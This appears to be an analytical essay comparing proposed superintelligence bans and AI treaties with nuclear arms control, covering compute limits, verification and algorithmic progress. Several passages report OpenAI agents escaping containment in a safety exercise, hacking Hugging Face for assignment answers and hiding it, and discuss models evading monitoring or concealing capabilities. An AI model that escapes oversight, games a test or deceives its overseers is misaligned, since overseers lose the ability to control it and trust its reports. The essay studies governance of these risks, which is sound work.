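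A rough calculation shows what the 16-chip limit would catch. The draft rates an H100 at 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second. If 16 of them run at 40 percent of that speed, a plausible rate for training, they manage about 6.3 × 10^15 operations a second. An owner with no inspectors would then need:

- about 18 days to reach 10^22 operations
- about six months to reach 10^23
- about five years to reach 10^24

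The limit on chips therefore protects the main ban fairly well. It protects the ban on improving existing models much less, because a small unmonitored group could break that ban within six months.

MIRI also wants to restrict research, since a better training method could undermine any limit on computing. The agency would control or ban work on more capable models, more efficient chips, and ways to train a model on ordinary computers or across scattered sites. Countries could not publish, teach or pay for banned research. The agency could interview researchers who have worked on these subjects, track their employment, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The draft quotes David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, who said there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a huge computing budget to develop a frontier model. It is easier to imagine monitoring so few leading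 experts, but many more people could contribute a useful idea.

This is probably the hardest part to reconcile with free speech. The drafters' precedent is the American doctrine that some nuclear information is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. The courts could have tested this doctrine in 1979, when the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from describing how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case.

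### What the draft borrows from nuclear treaties

The draft borrows from the NPT by giving members access to a technology in return for inspections. Members could own AI chips and use AI within the limits, while the agency would normally refuse sales to countries outside the treaty. The draft also follows the NPT in leaving many technical details out of the main text, providing for regular review conferences, and letting a country withdraw if "extraordinary events" threaten its "supreme interests".

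The draft agreement departs from the NPT where its drafters think the NPT failed. Four countries acquired nuclear weapons outside that treaty, and the drafters argue that even one superintelligence would be as dangerous as a large nuclear war. The draft therefore has no equivalent of the five nuclear-weapon states, and the same limits would apply to the United States, China and everyone else. Before leaving, a country would have to give twelve months' notice, compared with three under the NPT, and surrender or disable its large groups of chips.

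The agency's structure comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its executive council would have 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, but none would have a veto, a condition Bernard Baruch had also insisted on in 1946. A simple majority could order an inspection of a suspected site, and the host country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours.

The draft's enforcement provisions go well beyond those of any nuclear treaty. If there were "credible evidence" that a country was trying to build superintelligence, even one that had never joined, any member could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. Members would normally have to try sanctions and the Security Council first, and explain their reasons publicly. They would not need the council's permission, though it would review each attack afterwards. The other members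 would promise not to treat a measured attack as a provocation. The draft would thus legalise, among its members, some of the pre-emptive attacks Schelling feared in a disarmed world.

### The Sanders–Casar bill

On 3 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) links the announcement to an incident that summer, when more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise. They hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the answers to their assignment, and tried to hide what they were doing.

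The bill its sponsors introduced on 23 September combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). The ban would cover any system that outperforms humans in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The pause would cover models trained with at least 10^25 operations, ten times MIRI's limit. It would begin immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had a full staff and clear rules. After that, any company building or selling such models would need a charter from the department.

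The definition of superintelligence was narrowed before the bill was introduced. An earlier summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across "a broad range" of tasks. A lawyer could have argued that this outlawed models already on sale. People could still disagree about how many tasks count as "most" in the introduced version.

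The department could also act before a model crossed that line. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the bill would ban systems with "precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive humans, modify their own functions or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Companies would have to submit their plans before development and get approval before public release. Penalties would include up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to the penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, and a "corporate death penalty".

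A weakness of the pause is that its length depends on the administration. A president who disliked AI could prolong it indefinitely by leaving posts empty, while one who wanted to end it could fill the department quickly and write lenient rules.

Some employees of AI companies support the bill. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) quotes two of them, a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". Casar said that others, including people in the industry, object to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would require the new department to work with the State Department to pursue such agreements, but the American pause would not depend on them.

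The bill had little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress of September 2026, and it will lapse unless it passes before that Congress ends in January 2027. A Democrat and a Republican introduced a milder bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, on the day Sanders and Casar announced theirs, according to Common Dreams. It would have a federal agency publish voluntary guidelines on using AI agents safely.

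### The British bill

On 8 September, Alex Sobel, a Labour member of the British Parliament, introduced the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* to ban superintelligence. The bill, written by the campaign group ControlAI, defines superintelligence by its power over the state. It would ban any system that could seriously damage national security by overcoming or getting round the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police.

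The draft would restrict much of the work on weaker systems. Ministers would have to list four dangerous skills: hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing weapons or other high-risk technology. A developer who materially improved an AI system's ability in one of them could face prosecution for reckless disregard of the risk. The draft would also ban automated AI research, in which AI systems do a substantial part of the work of improving AI without a person approving each main stage. Leading AI companies are already working towards such automation, so this ban may be the first provision to affect them.

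The heaviest penalties would be life imprisonment for individuals and, for companies, a fine of £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Courts would normally have to order the model destroyed. The ban would also bind the government, but it would apply only to work done or directed in Britain. Ministers would have to seek a worldwide treaty.

| | 2025 statement | MIRI's draft treaty | Sanders–Casar bill | ControlAI's draft bill |
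|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it | Unlimited | Permanent ban, temporary pause | Permanent |
| Test for superintelligence | Significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks | Could destroy humanity | Beats humans at most tasks, or could destroy or disempower humanity | Could defeat or evade the British authorities |
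| Limits on lesser systems | None stated | Large training runs, chips and research | Large training runs and dangerous traits | Dangerous skills and automated research |
| Heaviest sanction | None | Military attack on data centres | 20 years in prison | Life in prison |

Because these definitions differ, an AI that outperformed people at most office work but posed no threat to the police or the army would be illegal under the American bill but might be legal under the British one.

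More than 70 members from both houses of Parliament, including 15 former ministers, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 11 September. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that they asked him to back the bill and to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to pursue an international agreement. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach, but *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) found that ministers were open to narrower measures on national security. Parliament scheduled the next debate for 13 November. Bills from individual members very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, so this one is unlikely to succeed without government support.

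### What governments have signed

The governments that want international action on AI have asked for better testing. On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway published a joint appeal, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The official page lists 22 signatories, who represent 20 countries and the European Commission:

- **Europe:** Denmark, Estonia, Finland (its president and prime minister), Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and the European Commission
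- **Elsewhere:** Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates

The appeal calls for companies to adopt safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to judge the risks. Governments would coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. UN members would explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together "when capability thresholds are crossed". The appeal does not propose any bans, define those thresholds or specify what would happen next.

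Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, welcomed that week's calls for action but wanted more. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026), he asks every country to license AI companies, make executives criminally liable for significant harm, and stop the development of AI that can improve itself. The last measure would ban one capability rather than superintelligence as a whole.

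Nine governments and nine companies signed a longer text in Paris on 9 November. The governments were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. According to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the companies included Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had hacked a few months earlier. Google and Meta did not sign, and neither did any Chinese company.

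The Paris Declaration is more detailed than the September appeal but weaker on two important points. The appeal called for mandatory testing, but in Paris the developers promised to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with their existing practices. The appeal also called for governments to explore an international institution, while the declaration asks only whether "a cooperation mechanism would help" with reporting incidents.

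Under the firmer commitments, developers will disclose their models' known risks and build ways to shut models down, including during training and internal use. Governments will give whistle-blowers confidential channels, and all the signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations. But the text sets no level of danger at which a model must be shut down, and it doesn't prohibit companies from building superintelligence.

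### The American and Chinese positions

President Trump has rejected international control of AI. At the UN General Assembly on 22 September, he repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" it and described a race with China, saying "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Trump prefers "superintelligence" as a name for AI because he thinks "artificial" makes it sound fake.

Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Its commitments to manage risk are voluntary, so the companies remain free to keep developing more powerful models.

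Supporters of a ban disagree with Trump about what the winner of such a race would get. Sobel argued in PoliticsHome that no country could "possess and wield" a superintelligence as a weapon, because nobody would control it, and that it would endanger its builder as much as anyone else. If so, the United States and China would both gain from stopping, even if neither trusted the other, whereas Trump's view implies that a country that stopped first would give up an enormous advantage.

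China's public statements are compatible with either a ban or testing. Stanisland Magazine's *AI Bill* (2026) quotes President Xi Jinping as saying that AI should "always remain under human control", which supporters of either could accept. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, responding to an essay by Amodei, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the governance of AI. The spokesman was objecting to American rivalry and gave little indication of what limits China would accept.

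On 1 and 2 September, the United States and China endorsed a set of G20 principles that advise against creating new regulators specifically for AI, according to Forkast. Sanders urged Trump to discuss limits on AI, including a ban on superintelligence, with Xi, who visited Washington later that month. Neither country signed the September appeal or the Paris Declaration.

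## What the nuclear record implies for a ban on frontier AI

Supporters of a ban on superintelligence borrow clauses from nuclear treaties, and opponents point out that few of those treaties eliminated any weapons. Both sides are comparing very different technologies. Nobody has built a superintelligence yet, and the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls every year, while a bomb still needs roughly as much plutonium as it did decades ago.

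### Objections to the comparison itself

Yann LeCun, a neural network pioneer and Meta's former chief AI scientist, thinks the fear of AI rests on a mistaken picture of engineering. In an interview for Time's *Yann LeCun*, he said that expecting a superintelligence to escape as soon as someone switches it on is like expecting engineers in 1960 to put a thousand people on the first transatlantic jet without testing it. Airliners became very safe through decades of careful work, and he expects AI to become safe the same way. *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026) reproduces a keynote from that year's UN Open Source Week in which LeCun preferred to compare AI with the printing press and spoke of "medieval obscurantism".

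If LeCun is right, AI has faults to find and fix but nothing that calls for a ban. Aircraft engineers learned a good deal from crashes, but supporters of a ban think the first serious failure of a superintelligence might leave no one alive to learn from it. LeCun's argument therefore works only if weaker systems reveal the faults of stronger ones in time. The OpenAI agents that escaped a safety exercise in the summer of 2026 fit either view, since the company found a fault in a system too weak to do lasting harm, but only after the agents had broken into another company.

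Other critics accept that AI is dangerous but think nuclear weapons are the wrong model for it. According to ITPro Today's *AI vs. Nuclear Weapons*, Francesca Rossi, IBM's head of AI ethics, objected that nuclear weapons are one application of a wider technology, while AI has many applications. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) argues that this difference matters for inspections. A country can run power reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium, so inspectors know which activities to worry about. No such line separates an AI model that helps a chemist design a drug from one that helps a terrorist make a nerve agent. Klyman and Piliero would rather restrict what governments do with AI, much as Washington and Moscow agreed on rules for warships operating close together without limiting the ships. That might work for propaganda or cyberattacks, which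 governments order, but it would not help with a system that nobody controls.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) defends a more modest form of the comparison. It reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and finds that many of them do not need the two technologies to be alike. Some use nuclear history to warn about policies that would fail, and others to show that governments have taken radical proposals seriously before. This defence is fair, but because the technologies differ, AI negotiators can use the nuclear record only to identify problems they might otherwise miss, not to judge how likely those problems are.

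### Banning something before it exists

All four attempts at nuclear abolition would have required governments to give up weapons they already relied on. A ban on superintelligence would require them to forgo something no army's plans depend on. If nuclear abolition failed mainly because governments thought they needed the weapons, an early AI ban should have a better chance. Governments accepted this kind of ban in the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which prohibits nuclear weapons in orbit, where no country had stationed any.

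Waiting would also make a ban harder to enforce. Unlike a warhead, which technicians can take apart, an AI model can't be recalled once people have copied the file. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a fuller version of MIRI's proposal, adds that once a dangerous model exists, inspectors would have to control who runs it as well as who trains new ones. That would require much more intrusive monitoring of ordinary computing.

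However, companies already sell the precursors of superintelligence, whereas no company was selling orbital bombs in 1967. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Investors expect to earn that money back from more capable models.

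There has also been no AI equivalent of Hiroshima. Carl Robichaud, who helps run a programme on nuclear weapons at the charity Longview Philanthropy, writes in Asterisk that AI is where nuclear science was in the 1930s, when anyone who warned of an atomic bomb sounded like a crank. The physicist Leo Szilard urged his colleagues at that stage to keep their fission research secret, but he had limited success at best, according to a study that Hatz reviews. So at least one effort to restrain the bomb began before it existed, but acting early did not help much when few people could see the danger.

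Zaidi and Dafoe draw a related lesson from the Baruch Plan of 1946. After a shock, proposals that would normally look naive can become official policy, but much of the support is brief or cynical. The American government had lost whatever hope it had in international control by mid-1946, less than a year after Hiroshima. If an AI disaster gave governments a similar opportunity, they would have little time to write a treaty from scratch, which is a good reason to draft one now, even though no government is ready to sign it.

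### Would governments want to stop?

Des Browne, a former British defence secretary who has also worked on nuclear disarmament, thinks a ban should appeal to every government. In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, he argues that a superintelligence, unlike a nuclear weapon, is not just an instrument, because it could improve itself, copy itself and resist being shut down, and that no country gains from owning something it cannot control. MIRI's campaigners put the point more starkly in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, calling AI development "a race to suicide". But they admit that a leader who saw a 95 percent chance of great wealth and power, and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone, might take the gamble.

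Many leaders' estimates probably fall between that gamble and certain death, where the argument is harder to make. Suppose a president believes that a superintelligence has a 10 percent chance of destroying humanity and a 90 percent chance of giving its builder a decisive advantage. If a rival will build one anyway, stopping alone leaves the president's country exposed to the same 10 percent risk and gives the rival the advantage. A frightened leader might therefore keep racing. Stopping makes sense if it also stops the rival, and the president would need some way to check that the rival had stopped. Browne's argument works without verification only if leaders are almost certain of disaster.

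The American and Chinese governments are not worried enough to halt frontier AI development. Scher and colleagues concede that this was so in mid-2025, and President Trump has since said that whoever wins superintelligence wins. Many American officials similarly thought the bomb gave their country diplomatic power and, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, expected to keep the monopoly for many years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, believed the Soviet Union lacked both the industry and the good uranium ore it needed, but the American monopoly ended after four years.

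The American lead in AI may be much shorter. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A lead that short is a weak reason to refuse an agreement, because a rival could soon have whatever the leader has. People who expect AI to take over AI research reply that six months might be enough to pull far ahead. On either view, an American pause without China would probably achieve little.

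Rival powers could also agree on nuclear limits because a country can have enough nuclear weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that once a country is sure it can retaliate, further warheads add little, whereas AI has no obvious level beyond which more stops being useful. Boudreaux and colleagues, as described by Hatz, argue that the NPT became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the bomb spreading. They doubt that the major powers will agree on AI before sharing some idea of what a stable balance would be.

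Dan Hendrycks and colleagues hope to create such a balance deliberately. Under their proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, each power would deter the other from building a superintelligence by threatening to sabotage its data centres. The threat could give both governments a reason to negotiate, but it would also reward the one that hid its data centres best or struck first. Schelling worried about similar incentives in a disarmed world.

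### The countries that make the chips

Countries without advanced AI companies could sign a ban without the United States or China, but they would repeat the experience of the TPNW, whose members had no nuclear weapons to give up. Some of them do have leverage that the TPNW's members lacked. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines that print the most advanced chips. Taiwan makes most of those chips, and South Korea makes most of the fast memory used with them. The Netherlands, which cast the only vote against the TPNW in 2017, could probably do more for an AI ban than most of the 122 countries that voted in favour.

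Nuclear exporters have used this kind of power. After India's test in 1974, they listed equipment they would sell only under international inspection, and formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Robichaud compares the early NPT to "a white picket fence", and thinks the export rules did much to turn it into a real barrier. But the exporters were trying to keep new countries from getting the bomb. They never tried to make the United States or the Soviet Union disarm, and could hardly have done so, since both were leading exporters.

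The chip-making countries would have the same difficulty with Washington. American companies design most AI chips, and American suppliers make parts of ASML's machines. South Korea and Taiwan count on American help against stronger neighbours, and the Netherlands belongs to NATO, so none of these governments would lightly cut off American AI companies. The Dutch government has kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China, but under American pressure. Taiwan also could not easily join a treaty, since few countries recognise its government. Existing chips would keep running for years after a supply cutoff, so the cutoff would slow an AI company without stopping it.

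Supply controls would therefore be much more useful for enforcing an agreement between the United States and China than for bringing one about. Klyman and Piliero wrote in 2024 that the two countries controlled more than two-thirds of the world's supply of AI computing power. If both wanted to stop developing frontier AI, they and the chip makers could deny everyone else the computing power to continue.

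Short of a ban, chip-making countries could require buyers to report where their chips are and accept inspections, which would create the records a later treaty would need. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", one of the proposals in Hatz's review, calls for member countries to regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely and limit chip supplies to non-members. Hatz notes the objection that such a club could divide the world into countries with advanced AI and countries without it. Critics have made the same objection to the NPT's division over nuclear weapons since 1968.

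### Would a research exemption repeat the laboratory dispute?

A ban that lasts until scientists know how to control superintelligence has to allow research into controlling it. Safety researchers would want to experiment on powerful models, and armed forces would want to study defences against AI-run cyberattacks. Reagan similarly defended missile-defence research as protection, but Gorbachev worried about what the Americans might have ready at the end of the ten-year period discussed at Reykjavik.

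A rival could raise Gorbachev's objection against a large, legal AI safety laboratory. When the ban ended, the host country would have trained staff, working chips and perhaps better methods than anyone else. This dispute could be harder to settle than the one at Reykjavik. The laboratory limit proposed in 1986 would at least have kept weapons out of space, but the same AI experiment can advance both safety and capability. For example, a researcher who trains a model to find mistakes in another model's reasoning may also have made a better reasoner.

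Some researchers hope to shorten any pause by having AI systems do the safety research, which would need a very wide exemption from the ban. Scher and colleagues consider this a reckless gamble. A system too weak to be dangerous may be unable to solve the safety problems, and one strong enough to solve them may already be out of control.

A permanent ban would avoid part of the problem, since nobody would need research to show when it could end. The demand for a research exemption is strongest under a conditional ban like the one in the October 2025 statement, which cannot end without research that its members might fight about.

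Other weapons treaties show two ways to write an exemption. The Biological Weapons Convention allows work for protective and other peaceful purposes, but inspectors cannot measure a purpose, and the Soviet Union hid much of its secret programme inside civilian institutes. India similarly described its 1974 bomb as a "peaceful nuclear explosive". The Chemical Weapons Convention is stricter because it also limits quantity, which inspectors can measure. Each party may keep up to one tonne of the most dangerous chemicals for research, medicine and protection, and inspectors visit the places that make them.

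An AI exemption would be safer if it followed the chemical model and allowed a fixed amount of computing at a few declared sites, preferably with researchers from several countries. Some danger would remain, because a discovery made with a small amount of computing might be useful with a large amount. But negotiators would have a specific limit to discuss, whereas Reagan and Gorbachev never discussed which tests would count as laboratory work.

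### Uranium, chips and algorithms

Inspectors of an AI ban would have to keep track of chips, the data centres that house them, and the methods for training models. Chips and data centres somewhat resemble bomb material, but training methods do not.

| | Plutonium and enriched uranium | Chips and data centres | Training methods and finished models |
|---|---|---|---|
| How easy they are to hide | Plants are hard to hide, a finished stock is easy | Large sites use a great deal of power, but 16 leading chips fit in two servers | A file on a drive, or an idea in someone's head |
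| Civilian use | Power reactors do not need bomb-grade material | The same chips train models and serve customers | The same methods improve harmless and dangerous models |
| Copying | Impossible | Impossible without advanced factories | Almost free |
| Change over time | Remains usable for thousands of years | Chips wear out, but better methods get more from each one | Researchers keep improving them |

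Advanced chips have one advantage over uranium for inspectors, who could start from sales records because a few factories have made nearly all the chips, most of them recently. Estimates of Russia's weapons uranium, by contrast, have a margin of error of 120 tonnes. Robichaud agrees that inspectors could find and watch large groups of chips, but he doubts they could easily tell whether the owners were using them for beneficial or harmful purposes.

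In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Romeo Dean and Thomas Larsen (2026) try to solve that problem for a slowdown by having each company log every computing job, including who ran it and what it was for. In their illustration, research on stronger models falls from 66 percent of a company's computing to 20 percent. They admit that basic logging would not stop a company determined to cheat, but they think extra auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent.

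Anthropic spends about $40 billion a year, so even a 6 percent gap would be $2.4 billion, more than five times what the company spent in 2023. A company could hide a serious research programme in a gap that size. This would not matter much if the aim were only to slow the industry, but it could defeat a ban that a single hidden project might break.

Inspections also give away secrets. Zaidi and Dafoe consider this one of the basic reasons the Baruch Plan failed, along with the order of its steps. The Soviet Union would have had to open its uranium resources to a survey before the United States gave up anything. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, complained that Moscow had only two cards to play, its uranium supplies and its scientific progress, and that Washington wanted to see both before deciding whether to continue the game. Stalin did not see giving up this kind of power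 as symbolic, though *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, the group behind the British bill, describes it as "largely symbolic".

AI companies already face a mild version of this conflict. In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic let METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, examine how far AI was speeding up the company's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. This was a voluntary review by a friendly American organisation. An American company would have far more reason to refuse a Chinese inspector, as would a Chinese company to refuse an American one.

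Inspectors would need a test that shows a computing job is legal without revealing its code, much as the bubble-detector test confirms that a warhead is genuine without revealing its design. Until such a test works reliably, a treaty would have to rely on inspectors in data centres, and governments would have to decide how much those inspectors could see.

### How better algorithms erode a fixed limit

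Most proposals for a pause or ban limit the number of operations a developer may use to train a model. But researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale. Its central estimate was that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls sixfold every year.

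Suppose MIRI's limit of 10^24 operations took effect today and algorithms kept improving at that rate. The largest legal training run would then be worth more each year, measured in today's operations (its "effective compute"):

- After one year, 6 × 10^24
- After two years, 6 × 6 × 10^24, or 3.6 × 10^25
- After three years, 6 × 6 × 6 × 10^24, or 2.16 × 10^26

The unchanged limit would permit 216 times as much effective compute. To keep it as strict as it was at the start, inspectors would have to lower it to about 4.6 × 10^21 operations. That is below the threshold at which MIRI's draft requires approval, and a group of 16 chips, which is small enough to escape monitoring, could perform that many operations in just over eight days.

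These figures are very uncertain. Ho and colleagues' estimates ranged from no improvement to a fiftyfold reduction each year, because they depended heavily on three families of models from Meta. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) used an older estimate of three times a year, which would give the legal run 27 times as much effective compute after three years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that chips also provide about 1.3 times as much computing per dollar each year. Combined with the sixfold rate, this would give someone with a fixed budget about 475 times as much effective compute after three years.

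Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has since reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, and that some of these were among the most capable models in the world. He attributes most of the recent growth in ability to better algorithms. At the sixfold rate, a training run within MIRI's limit would, after about two years and seven months, match what 10^26 operations achieve today.

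California's AI safety law, which applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, has already run into this problem. Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish said that relying on this threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). Anthropic now wants a threshold of 10^25, although McCandlish expects the change to affect his company more than most others.

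Kaplan's figures alarmed some people who had hoped to enforce a pause by monitoring chips. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, worried that unmonitored computing might soon be enough to train a dangerous model. Another forum member, Vladimir Nesov, replied that this depends on how much computing the dangerous abilities need. Anthropic's strongest models may have used more than 10^26 operations, so a limit could still keep such models out of reach for a while.

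A more hopeful reply is that an agreement could slow the improvement in algorithms, because researchers need computing to test their ideas. Kaplan still calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula in which the speed of progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research computing to the power 0.45. Applied to the sixfold rate, the formula gives a rough idea of what limits on research might achieve.

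| What the agreement cuts | Yearly improvement | Growth in effective compute after three years | Time until a legal run is worth 10^26 of today's operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing except the size of training runs | 6 times | 216 times | 2.6 years |
| Research computing, to a tenth | 1.9 times | 6.7 times | 7 years |
| Research computing and research labour, each to a tenth | 1.2 times | 1.7 times | 26 years |

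On these assumptions, a ban could last for decades, but only if it stopped most of the research as well as the large training runs. Scher and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without the formula. They think enforcement is possible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute. Even so, a single discovery could shorten that time. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven.

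AI systems that do research could also upset it. In Tadepalli's formula, if they multiplied research labour by ten, progress would be slightly faster than before even with a tenth of the computing. Those systems would need chips to run on, so an agreement would limit them if it counted all computing, but not if it counted only training runs.

### Could a managed AI regime last for decades?

Robichaud thinks weak rules are worth having because they can become stronger. The NPT began with few members and poor inspections. It took about thirty years and several scares, including India's test and Iraq's secret weapons programme, to make the system much tougher. The blogger Signore Galilei, in *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), also concludes from the Baruch Plan that partial, targeted enforcement may be more feasible than putting a dangerous technology under one authority.

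Governments would probably not have thirty years to improve AI rules. While they slowly improved nuclear inspections, the amount of uranium or plutonium in a bomb stayed much the same, so each improvement left the world better protected. An AI agency would have to tighten its limits every year just to maintain the same level of protection. The nuclear regime also survived several failures. Four countries built bombs outside the NPT, and none of them has used one in war. Regulators could learn from many AI accidents if LeCun is right about the danger, but they might not be able to recover from the first if Browne is right.

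Companies have begun to propose limits that would not go out of date so quickly. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that laboratories agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training. Each laboratory would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea but thought the measure missed too much. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives his example of three Claude models that had nearly identical loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own index of ability because their later training differed. A limit on loss alone could push companies towards more of that later training, which carries its own risks.

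Kaplan would instead combine tests of what finished models can do, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much of the work of building new models AI does. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Tests of ability directly address the problem of better algorithms, but evaluators can run them only once a model exists, and a model that can evade monitoring might also hide what it can do. For now, the companies would also be setting their own limits, as the nuclear-armed states have done.

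A managed AI regime could well survive for decades as a set of offices, conferences and inspections. The NPT has lasted more than half a century despite its members' quarrels. The regime's limits would be much less likely to keep restraining anyone unless governments also restricted research and kept lowering the thresholds. A regime that strict would come close to a ban and would need the same chip register, inspectors and cooperation between the United States and China.

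This makes the choice between managing and banning less sharp for AI than it was for nuclear weapons, at least at first. Campaigners for a ban could support a chip register without giving anything up, because their treaty would need one too. They have more reason to be wary of voluntary promises like those in the White House accord, which could reassure the public while the companies train the next generation of models.
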